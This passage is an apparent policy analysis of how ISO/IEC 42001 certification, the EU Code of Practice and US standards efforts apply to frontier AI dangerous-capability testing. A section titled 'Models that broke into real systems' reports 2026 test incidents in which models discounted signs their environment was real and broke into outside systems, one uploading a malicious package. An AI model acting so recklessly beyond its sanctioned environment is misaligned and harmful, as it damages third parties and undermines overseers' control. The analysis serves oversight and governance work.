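ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set an upper bound, a number of tries or a confidence level. Some industries do set numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of aviation, which limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure to demonstrate this from experience alone, so engineers also have to work out how each part could fail. AI developers understand far less about how their models produce answers, so they depend more on tests.

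### What the auditor can object to before the test

Laxton could limit its AI management system to the team that runs its chat service and leave out the researchers who train and test the models. The standard doesn't forbid such a narrow scope, though an auditor could record a failure if Laxton had not documented it or had not considered its circumstances and interested parties when setting it. The auditor would never see the evaluation, and the certificate would still be accurate if it described the scope correctly. Suppose instead that Laxton, like Stern, includes its researchers.

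The auditor would then look at the risk criteria. Laxton would fail if it had no criteria for deciding whether this risk was acceptable, or if its records showed that somebody had chosen the 50 per cent limit after seeing the score. Laxton set the limit a month before the test. The auditor may be alarmed that Laxton would accept a model that could fix nearly half of these experiments. But while the standard requires companies to justify the controls they include or leave out, it has no similar rule for the limits they choose.

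The impact assessment gives the auditor more grounds to question Laxton because it must cover foreseeable misuse. If the assessment didn't mention biological weapons, the auditor could point out that Laxton had evidently foreseen this misuse, since it had tested for it. Laxton could probably fix the omission by adding a paragraph calling such misuse very unlikely. The auditor could ask for the reasoning behind that estimate, but the standard doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

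Once Laxton has identified the risk, the statement of applicability must include it, because a note in ISO's published text requires the statement to reflect all identified risks and the controls that address them. The auditor could compare the statement with Laxton's risk assessment and record a failure if the risk appeared in only one.

### What the auditor can object to in the test

Both companies list the control on verification and validation in their statements of applicability, so the auditor asks for their test plans and results. Laxton would fail if it had tested an old version of the model, skipped two of its ten tasks or had no rule for scoring the answers.

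The auditor can also ask about competence. The standard requires a company to determine what skills its staff need for work that affects its AI performance, and to keep evidence that they have them. Two software engineers would not meet this requirement if Laxton had decided that its testers needed to know microbiology, but they would if it had decided that testers needed only "experience of testing models".

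The requirement that risk assessments can produce valid results is more promising for the auditor. Suppose Laxton's risk assessment describes an attacker who gets past the model's refusals. Laxton's test didn't examine that risk, and the auditor could record the mismatch without judging the biology. But if the assessment describes only a user who asks directly and gives up when the model refuses, the test matches the risk. A vague or narrow risk assessment therefore exposes Laxton to less criticism than a good one.

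An auditor might also cite the definition of a requirement, which includes expectations that are "generally implied" by custom or common practice. If frontier developers customarily remove a model's refusals before testing it for dangerous capabilities, the auditor could argue that Laxton should have done so too. This argument seems unlikely to succeed, because auditors normally have to tie a nonconformity to a specific clause or to the company's own procedures, and Laxton could reply that developers' practices still vary.

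### How the stricter company gets the worse report

Stern's procedure gives the outside laboratory four weeks with the final model. Training overran, so the laboratory got 11 days with a nearly final version, and Stern released the model on the planned date. Stern's internal auditor records a nonconformity. Stern then has to correct the problem and consider how to prevent a repeat. The correction might be to let the laboratory finish its work after the release. If Stern ignores the finding, the certification body could treat that as a separate failure.

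Laxton planned an afternoon of testing and carried it out, so its internal auditor has nothing to report, and the outside auditor may not either. Laxton has a cleaner record than Stern, even though its evaluation is far worse than Stern's shortened one.

A reader can learn little about a company from a clean audit without knowing how demanding the company's procedures were. IBM reports that its Granite models were certified in less than three months with no nonconformities, and it considers this evidence of mature AI governance. That may well be right, but a company with undemanding procedures could get the same result.

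The audit could also give Stern a reason to weaken its procedure. To prevent a repeat, Stern could move the release date whenever training overruns, or it could change the procedure so that the laboratory gets four weeks "where practicable". The second option is much less disruptive and would make later audits easier to pass. A good auditor would ask why Stern had weakened the rule, but the standard would not necessarily require the company to restore it.

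### What an audit could add to a safety framework

Despite these problems, certification could be valuable to Stern's customers and the public because it could provide a regular outside check that has no equivalent in the Seoul commitments. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 says organisations can combine it with generally accepted frameworks, other standards and their own experience. Stern could therefore make its whole frontier safety framework part of its AI management system. An outside auditor would then regularly check whether Stern ran the tests it had promised, whether the right manager accepted the remaining risk and whether anyone followed up on problems.

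The standard also covers management issues that safety frameworks tend to neglect. In their October 2025 memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ziosi and colleagues found that most frameworks omit or leave unclear whether the company provides enough resources for managing risk. They also recommended that companies commit to improving their risk management, not just to updating their frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to make resources available and promote continual improvement. An auditor who learned that Stern had given its biology testers no budget could record this as a failure of leadership.

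The memo compares the frameworks mainly with ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. It leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only part of what that standard covers. The findings about resources and improvement still apply to ISO/IEC 42001, which has similar requirements, but they are not evidence that certified developers manage dangerous capabilities any better.

Certification would also produce useful records. If someone later used Stern's model in an attack, investigators could find out which version Stern tested, what the laboratory reported and who approved the release. They could learn much less from a company that had kept its evaluation informal.

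### Where the fit is poor

All these benefits depend on Stern having chosen a demanding evaluation. An auditor can hold Laxton to its 50 per cent limit just as firmly as Stern to its 5 per cent limit. Certification could make Laxton's evaluation look better than it is, because a buyer who sees both certificates cannot easily tell the companies apart.

The standard also asks organisations to determine risks partly from a system's intended use and the setting in which people will use it. This works well for software that sorts job applications. In discussing risk-management standards, Ziosi and colleagues note that general-purpose models have no single application, so it is unclear how a developer should define the context of the risks. A developer could reasonably describe a chatbot's intended use as "helping people with everyday work", which would steer the risk assessment towards risks such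 as wrong answers and biased advice, and away from help with weapons.

ISO/IEC 42001 also does not require outside testing. Several safety frameworks provide for it, and Ziosi and colleagues consider third-party evaluation crucial for frontier AI, but they found that risk-management standards rarely mention it.

The auditor may also lack the necessary expertise. HITRUST, a security certification organisation, says in *What about ISO 42001* that the standard intentionally doesn't go very deep into AI cybersecurity because it has to cover many other risks. HITRUST has a reason to stress this because it sells a competing form of assurance, but the same reasoning applies to biology. An audit team that has to cover data quality, fairness, record-keeping and suppliers probably won't include someone who can judge whether a virology test was too easy.

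### Five system cards in 96 days

Auditors visit once a year, but developers release models much more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's pre-release tests, came out on 28 May. Cards followed for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. All five cards could easily fall between two audits.

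An auditor can still examine the records afterwards. But if a developer skipped a test in June and the auditor found out in January, customers would have been using the model for about seven months. The audit could improve the next evaluation, but it would come too late to stop the release.

Speed also affects the tests themselves. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure. An auditor with no expertise in biology could help here by checking how much time the company planned for testing, how much the testers got and who agreed to any cut.

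Developers can save time by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. For example, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and Claude Sonnet 5 as less capable than its strongest models. Such a comparison is a sensible starting point, but a model that is weaker overall could still be better at one dangerous task.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, allows manufacturers to reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only if they systematically evaluate how the differences could affect safety. Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether AI developers do this when they rely on comparisons between models. ISO/IEC 42001 has no specific rule about such comparisons. Stern could write one into its procedures, and an auditor could then check that its staff followed it for every release.

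### What the developers' certificates cover

Frontier developers were among the first companies to get certified. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* reports that the consulting firm BCG described itself in January 2026 as one of the first 100 certified organisations worldwide. Google and Anthropic had announced their certificates more than a year earlier.

| Developer | Announced | Certification body named | Scope, as the developer describes it |
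|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6 December 2024 (Gemini app) and 18 December 2024 (Google Cloud) | None | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | 13 January 2025 | Schellman, accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board | Its AI management system |
| OpenAI | No date given | None | Its consumer and business AI products and models, as an AI producer and provider |

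OpenAI's description is the broadest. Its *Security & privacy* page includes models as well as products, and the word "producer" suggests that the scope covers developing AI as well as selling it. But OpenAI's other pages don't help a buyer confirm this. *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, shows which products fall under each of several audit programmes but doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to the *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certifications. These omissions don't show that OpenAI lacks a certificate, because the security page displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge. A buyer would need to see the certificate to learn who issued it and exactly what it covers.

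Anthropic directs buyers to its Trust Center for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its announcement says that the certification builds on existing work, including its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but doesn't say whether the auditors examined the evaluations that the policy requires. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists pre-release testing and outside certification as separate measures. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry dated 21 October 2025, but the entry describes the standard, not the scope of the audit.

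Like AWS, other large technology companies have certificates for particular services. Microsoft has one covering Microsoft Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, through which customers can use models from several developers. Microsoft says the certification body Mastermind issued another for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat. A certificate for a service that provides another developer's model doesn't necessarily cover how that developer trained and tested the model.

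Google's *HIPAA and additional ISO certifications for the Gemini app* (2024) makes the most sweeping claim, that the certification shows Gemini "has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". That sounds like a judgement on the product, which a management-system certificate can't provide. Twelve days later, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) similarly presented the Google Cloud certificate as further assurance that the company's AI services meet industry standards for quality, safety and ethics. Yet Google acknowledges on its compliance site that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

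Certification bodies can be much more modest about what a certificate shows. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2021), for Google's ISO 9001 quality management system, states that certification relies on samples and is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation. By the same reasoning, a buyer shouldn't treat an AI management certificate as assurance about what a model can't do.

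### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic treats several models as having reached it, including Claude Mythos 5.1 and, according to its September 2026 system card, Claude Opus 5.5. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and use such a weapon, and it decided that the model could not.

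An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2 but criticises the evidence. The decision relied heavily on experts' judgement of how well the model reasoned and advised. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

The reviewers also suspect that one automated test, in which people and models analysed and designed RNA sequences, did not draw out the model's full ability. Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two or three hours on it. The model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the units of text that models process), which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the resources. They recommend giving the model more resources or showing how its score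 changes as its budget increases.

Their most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside groups a nearly final version of the model to examine other risks, such as its ability to act autonomously.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could check some of this if the certificate's scope included the evaluation. The auditor could find out how many experts took part, whether Anthropic's own plan called for more, and whether the model got the budget the plan specified. The reviewers couldn't check any of these things because they had only public evidence. But they understood the tests well enough to suspect that a million tokens was too few, and an ordinary auditor probably wouldn't. If Anthropic's plan specified a million tokens, the auditor would find that Anthropic had followed its plan.

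The reviewers propose that an assessor with relevant expertise see all the unpublished data, ask follow-up questions and publish conclusions. They cite a report by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on one of Anthropic's risk reports. Published conclusions would give the public more information than a certificate does, since certification bodies generally share their detailed findings only with the client.

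Anthropic also chose the threshold and has changed its definition. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that an earlier version of the policy described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version describes a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is more specific, which should make decisions more consistent, but it also seems harder for a model to meet. An auditor could check that the company had planned the change and that the right people had approved it. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the developer to decide what risk is acceptable, and therefore whether the new threshold is too high.

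Thresholds may also be becoming less important. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluations of an earlier model, reports that the policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. This may be a more honest way to handle uncertain evidence, especially now that models get top marks on many of the tests, but it makes the auditor's work harder. Anyone can check whether a score of 3 per cent is below a limit of 5 per cent. If a developer concludes from a dozen kinds of evidence that the overall risk is low, an auditor without specialist knowledge can confirm little more than that the responsible people considered the evidence and signed the conclusion.

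### Models that broke into real systems

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases. The testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, but concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

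Meta and Google had similar problems. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Anthropic had announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate about a year and a half before it began disclosing the incidents, so certification doesn't guarantee that a developer will test its models safely. It is much harder to say whether certification made such incidents less likely. The scope of the certificates might not include the teams that ran the tests. Nobody has counted the accidents that certified procedures prevented, and there are too few incidents and companies to compare certified developers with uncertified ones. A company with good procedures may also detect and disclose more of its mistakes than a careless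 one.

The incidents do show where an ordinary audit could help. An auditor doesn't need to understand biology, or even much about AI, to ask an engineer to try opening an outside website from a test machine that the company's procedures require to be isolated. If the page loads, the auditor has found a nonconformity. The company would then have to correct the connection, look for the cause and check whether other test machines have the same fault. But a yearly audit would catch the fault before it caused harm only by luck, so the company would need to make the same check itself before every test.

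Isolating the machines would prevent this kind of break-in but would not make the models behave less recklessly. For the audit to cover that problem, a developer would have to test what its models do when they find evidence that a target is real, and set a limit on how often it would accept a model continuing anyway. Like Laxton, it could choose a lenient limit and still pass.

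## Rules written for frontier models: the EU Code of Practice and the American INCITS project

A developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 still chooses its own tests for dangerous capabilities and its own pass mark. The European Union now has a code for frontier models that leaves developers much less choice about the tests, and an American committee has started work on its own framework, but neither changes the text of ISO/IEC 42001.

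### What the European Code requires

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The code took a little over nine months to draft, compared with 21 months for EN 18286, the EU's quality standard for high-risk systems, and almost 40 for ISO/IEC 42001.

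The Code addresses dangerous capabilities in its chapter on safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, beginning with a safety framework much like the ones companies promised in Seoul. Every developer must then assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a developer could fail to identify one of these risks and still have a consistent set of documents.

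For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with "systemic risk tiers", the Code's term for capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model hasn't reached. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead.

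By the time it releases the model, the developer must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It includes the evaluation results, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Reading the samples can help reveal that a model failed a task because of a software bug or because it refused to try.

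### Stern and Laxton under the Code

The two invented developers from the previous section, Stern and Laxton, could both pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The Code separates them quickly.

| What the Code requires | Stern | Laxton |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out at least as much ability as a likely attacker could | Tested a version without refusals, with search tools and software | Tested the version that refuses most dangerous requests |
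| Testers who know both AI and the danger | An outside laboratory | Two of its own engineers |
| Enough time, such as 20 business days for most risks | Planned four weeks, gave 11 days | One afternoon |
| Independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions | Yes, if the laboratory doesn't depend on Stern | None |
| Sound methods, which can include large enough samples | 100 tasks | 10 tasks |

Laxton would probably fail on every row. It couldn't justify its test by assuming an attacker who gives up at the first refusal, because the Code requires developers to test their safeguards against people trying to get round them. It also couldn't decide that "experience of testing models" was enough for its testers, because the Code gives examples of suitable qualifications, including a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field.

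Stern's original plan matches the Code's example almost exactly, since four weeks is 20 business days, but its shortened test of 11 days falls well below that. If Stern rewrote its procedure to require four weeks only "where practicable", an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could no longer object to the shorter test, but the AI Office still could.

The independence rule is stricter than the one for certification bodies. An outside evaluator must not depend financially on the developer, so a laboratory that earned most of its income from Stern might not qualify. A developer can go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception seems reasonable while few laboratories can do the work, but a developer could also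 use it after putting off qualified evaluators with unattractive terms.

### Who sets the threshold

Under the Code, the developer still sets the limit. Laxton would have to justify its limit of 50 per cent, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require, and add a safety margin for errors such as a test that failed to draw out the model's full ability. But the Code sets no maximum that Laxton's limit would exceed, so somebody at the AI Office would have to be able and willing to argue that a model which can fix nearly half of a novice's failed experiments is dangerous.

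Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the Office is enforcing rules whose key definitions still come partly from the companies. What counts as "safe", what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing are decisions, and Martino Lena wants a public classification that would make companies disclose them as decisions, without prescribing how to make them. This would make it much easier to see that Stern's limit is 5 per cent and Laxton's is 50, but it wouldn't make Laxton change its limit, except perhaps through embarrassment.

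### A rule that moves with the field

The Code is less prone than ISO/IEC 42001 to becoming outdated because it requires developers to keep up with current methods. They must use evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what most providers already accept. If researchers found a better way to uncover a model's hidden abilities, developers would have to take it into account without any change to the Code.

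That flexibility means a company can't know for certain that it complies, and an inspector needs enough expertise to judge where the forefront is. An ordinary certification body would struggle to apply such a rule. A specialist regulator is better suited to it, provided it can hire people with that expertise.

The Code's timetable also matches the pace of model releases more closely. A developer must review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt the framework, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Each new model needs a report by the time of release, so Anthropic's five releases in 96 days would each need one. For its most capable models, the developer usually has to update the report at least every six months.

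Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the Code also sets conditions for relying on a comparison between a new model and one already assessed. A developer can do less for a "similarly safe or safer" model only if it foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm, the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk), and nothing else known about the model suggests it is more dangerous. A model that is weaker overall but better at virology should therefore not qualify for the exemption for biological risk.

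The EU Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, the developer must file a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days for damage to critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. Some of the break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed in 2026 might have met the definition of a serious breach.

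### Signatures and legal force

Signing the Code is voluntary. As of September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the large Chinese developers were not on the list.

In April the European Commission listed 28 signatories to the Code of Practice. By September the list had lost eight names and gained one, leaving 21. None of the eight was a leading developer, so the decline is weak evidence that support for the Code has fallen. Most of the remaining signatories probably have no duties under the safety chapter, because it applies only to the most advanced models.

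A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does. Even adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code itself.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of the most advanced models got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the Office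 now expects companies to be ready.

The AI Office can test the model itself, which is its biggest difference from a certification body. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work. After four months, it is still unknown how often or how well the Office will use this power.

Some parts of the Code do resemble a management-system standard. Commitment 8 requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking its risks, to provide enough money, staff and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. This commitment has also needed explaining, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers how to interpret it, with a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities.

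In a recital, the Code's signatories recognise that they may be able to rely on international standards as far as these cover the Code's provisions. A developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly offer its audit reports as evidence that it provides resources and assigns responsibilities. The reports could not replace the evaluations in the Code, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not require anything equivalent.

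### A harmonised standard that nobody has requested

The Code may be temporary. Under the AI Act, providers can rely on it until a harmonised standard for their duties exists, and Article 40 provides for such standards (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). A developer that followed one would get a presumption of conformity, which the Code can't give.

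In March 2025, *The 2025 annual Union work programme for European standardisation* listed the standards the European Commission intended to request that year, and its entry on AI included the duties of general-purpose model providers. The Commission does not seem to have made that request. In May 2026 it listed ten areas in which it had requested AI standards, from data quality to human oversight, and all ten concerned high-risk systems.

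Waiting may be sensible. EN 18286 took 41 months from the Commission's request to its citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a request made in January 2027 would produce a usable standard in mid-2030. But the delay also gives others time to write a suitable text first. The Commission says that European standard-setting relies on international standards where it can, and agreements such as the one between CEN and ISO allow Europe to adopt one in full. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for high-risk systems because the aims didn't match. An international standard written for frontier models might match better.

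### INCITS 594

The most likely source of such a text is American. On 16 June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited people to join a new project at INCITS, the committee that published the American edition of ISO/IEC 42001. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the project's title as "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI" and its number as INCITS 594202x, where "202x" stands for the future year of publication.

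The framework will cover the most advanced general-purpose systems and their risks to public safety and security, such as advanced cyber threats and biological threats. It is meant to address every stage of risk management. Little else is public. ANSI's announcement contains no draft requirements, deadline or thresholds. In June the committee was still recruiting participants, and it has published no draft since.

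Rohit Israni and Chris Meserole speak for the project in the announcement. Israni chairs INCITS's AI committee and runs the company CertientAI. Meserole is executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, and was due to moderate a session on the project in July with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

ANSI doesn't mention ISO/IEC 42001, so how INCITS 594 relates to it has to be guessed from their subjects. The two could fit together well, with a developer running its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001 and using INCITS 594 for the part that deals with dangerous capabilities. If Laxton chose to adopt INCITS 594, an auditor would have an outside text to hold it to. Much depends on whether INCITS 594 contains requirements, because a developer could not be certified against guidance alone.

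The announcement doesn't mention taking the framework to ISO either, and no proposal to do so has become public. Doing so would take few steps, though, because ANSI already runs the secretariat of the AI subcommittee shared by ISO and the IEC, and 25 of the subcommittee's 49 voting members could approve a new project if at least five of them nominated experts. If they approved one in early 2027 and the work took the usual 36 months, an international standard for frontier risks would appear in 2030, about a year before the most likely date for a second edition of ISO/IEC 42001. That would fill the gap without revising the older standard.

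### Standards for the tests themselves

ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed part of the international series on testing AI, concerns the quality of generative systems that answer written prompts with text. It could help with basic questions that Laxton got wrong, such as how many tasks to run and how to report the uncertainty. But a quality test normally measures whether a system does what its users want, so a model that gave a would-be attacker clear and accurate instructions would do well on it.

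NIST has tried to speed up the first stage of standard-writing. In its "zero drafts" pilot, begun in 2025, NIST collects public comments, writes a preliminary draft and hands it to a standards body, which is free to change it. The subjects include testing and evaluation, and the documentation of models and data. The method could save a committee many months of work on a first draft. It also gives NIST considerable influence, because a committee in a hurry will tend to amend a draft rather than replace it.

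A 2026 report published by NIST lists testing methods and metrics among the subjects that people say urgently need standards. It also sketches a way to find out whether an AI standard achieves its aims. Studies that test this are rare, and they would be very useful for ISO/IEC 42001 and INCITS 594. If either standard makes no difference to how safely companies behave, it would be better to know before contracts and laws depend on it.

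### How California lets standards in

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely.

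SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards. It doesn't require ISO/IEC 42001, but a certificate that a company already holds is the easiest thing to cite, and its lawyers would probably welcome the citation. If INCITS finishes its framework, the framework will be a national standard, and every large developer will have to explain whether and how it uses it.

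A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose Stern wrote in its framework that it maintained an AI management system in line with ISO/IEC 42001. The standard would still be optional for the industry, but Stern would have a legal reason to keep following it. Stern could later remove the sentence, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

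This is a weaker form of entrenchment than Kentucky's, where a law names the standard. It could still spread further, because other companies copy the practices of the companies covered. It also favours whichever standards exist when lawyers draft the frameworks. In 2026 that meant general standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, since nobody had finished a standard for frontier risks.

### Too early or too late

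People who want to wait argue that the science of evaluation is too unsettled for a standard. In a 2024 document quoted by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, NIST wrote that "more work is needed on most or all sub-topics" before standards are possible. Two years later, researchers were still compiling lists of unsolved problems, such as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026). If a committee had chosen a set of biology questions as the standard test in 2024, the best models would now pass it easily. Developers might still be running that test to get certified, and buyers might still be accepting the result because it came with a certificate.

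The other side points to the companies' own safety frameworks, which fill the gap in the meantime. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or stated which capabilities would make it pause development.

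SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 52 per cent if it matched the best existing practice among the twelve companies on every criterion. Many people expect a consensus standard to record the industry's best existing practices. A company that only met such a standard would still miss nearly half of the marks.

SaferAI chose the criteria for these scores and assessed what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do. The low scores also slightly support the case for waiting, because nobody can yet calculate the probability that a model will help someone make a weapon. A developer that leaves the number out may be careless, or it may be honest about what it doesn't know. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the memo with Ziosi and many others that found similar weaknesses in company policies, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence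 than it would be from unconnected groups.

Both sides are partly right. Nobody knows what success rate on a troubleshooting test should stop a release, and any threshold written into a standard now would probably turn out to be wrong. But it has been clear for years that testers should remove a model's refusals, that somebody on the team should know biology, and that an afternoon of testing isn't enough. The Code requires all of this and leaves the numbers unspecified. INCITS could do the same now, which would rule out Laxton's test years earlier than waiting for the committee to agree on a threshold.

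### Who writes the rules

A committee would write a poor standard without frontier developers, who know more about their models than anyone else, but the standard might favor their interests if they dominated the committee. According to ETUC, Commission officials told Europe's AI standards committee in November 2025 that its delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. Companies can fill that shortage by paying their staff to attend, but universities and charities have to find outside funding.

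Independent chairs appointed by the Commission, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the EU Code. Marta Ziosi, who led the comparison of company frameworks with risk standards, was a vice-chair of one working group. Industry still influenced the contents, since the companies' own policies were the obvious place to look for workable measures. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with what leading companies had already committed to or done. The signatories have also formed a taskforce on how to apply the Code consistently, although the AI Office chairs it.

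If the Commission ever requests a harmonised standard for frontier models, the work would probably go to a less open body. The European Ombudsman quotes the Commission as saying that the European committee shares its minutes only with participants, because of data protection and copyright. The public could then find out what the standard required, usually by buying it, but not who had argued for a weaker version.

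INCITS has invited government, academia and civil society to take part, as well as industry. But the project's most prominent supporter is the Frontier Model Forum, and INCITS is part of ITI, a trade association for technology companies. On 7 December 2026, ITI (2026) proposed a unified federal approach to regulating frontier AI, timed for the new Congress. A trade association is free to lobby for a law while hosting a committee whose standard that law could one day cite, but because of this overlap, people outside the industry should look closely at who has votes on INCITS 594.

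Companies have also been offering rules through other channels. OpenAI published proposed international safety standards in September 2026, shortly before its chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the United Nations (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track misalignment risks*). In October the White House and several leading developers released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and mostly approves, but notes that it leaves questions open.

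*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have the government set the thresholds instead of companies. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. Six months looks very optimistic, since nobody has managed to do this so far. But government scientists can use classified knowledge about weapons that no standards committee could discuss, and they would have no product awaiting release while deciding whether 5 per cent was too high.

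## ISO 9001: what nearly forty years of revisions changed

ISO 9001, the quality management standard, has had six editions since 1987, the latest in September 2026. More than a million organisations use it, so its history is the longest record of what happens when ISO revises a management-system standard that many people already depend on. (Researchers often call it ISO 9000, which is the name of the family of standards it belongs to.)

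### From arms contracts to an international standard

An army can test a few of the artillery shells it buys by firing them, but testing every shell would use them all up. Military buyers therefore also took an interest in how their suppliers worked. In 1959 the US Department of Defense issued a specification, MIL-Q-9858, that required contractors to run a quality programme. NATO and the British Ministry of Defence later wrote similar rules, and in 1979 BSI published a civilian version, BS 5750.

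*Management Systems Standards* (Castka and Corbett, 2013), a review of more than 200 studies, explains that private manufacturers such as Ford and Toyota also began inspecting their suppliers' factories instead of just the parts that arrived. A supplier with ten customers could face ten audits and have to keep ten sets of documents. With a common standard, one outside audit could satisfy all ten customers. ISO published ISO 9001 in 1987 and based it on BS 5750, for which British firms already held about 6,000 certificates.

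### Who made companies get certified

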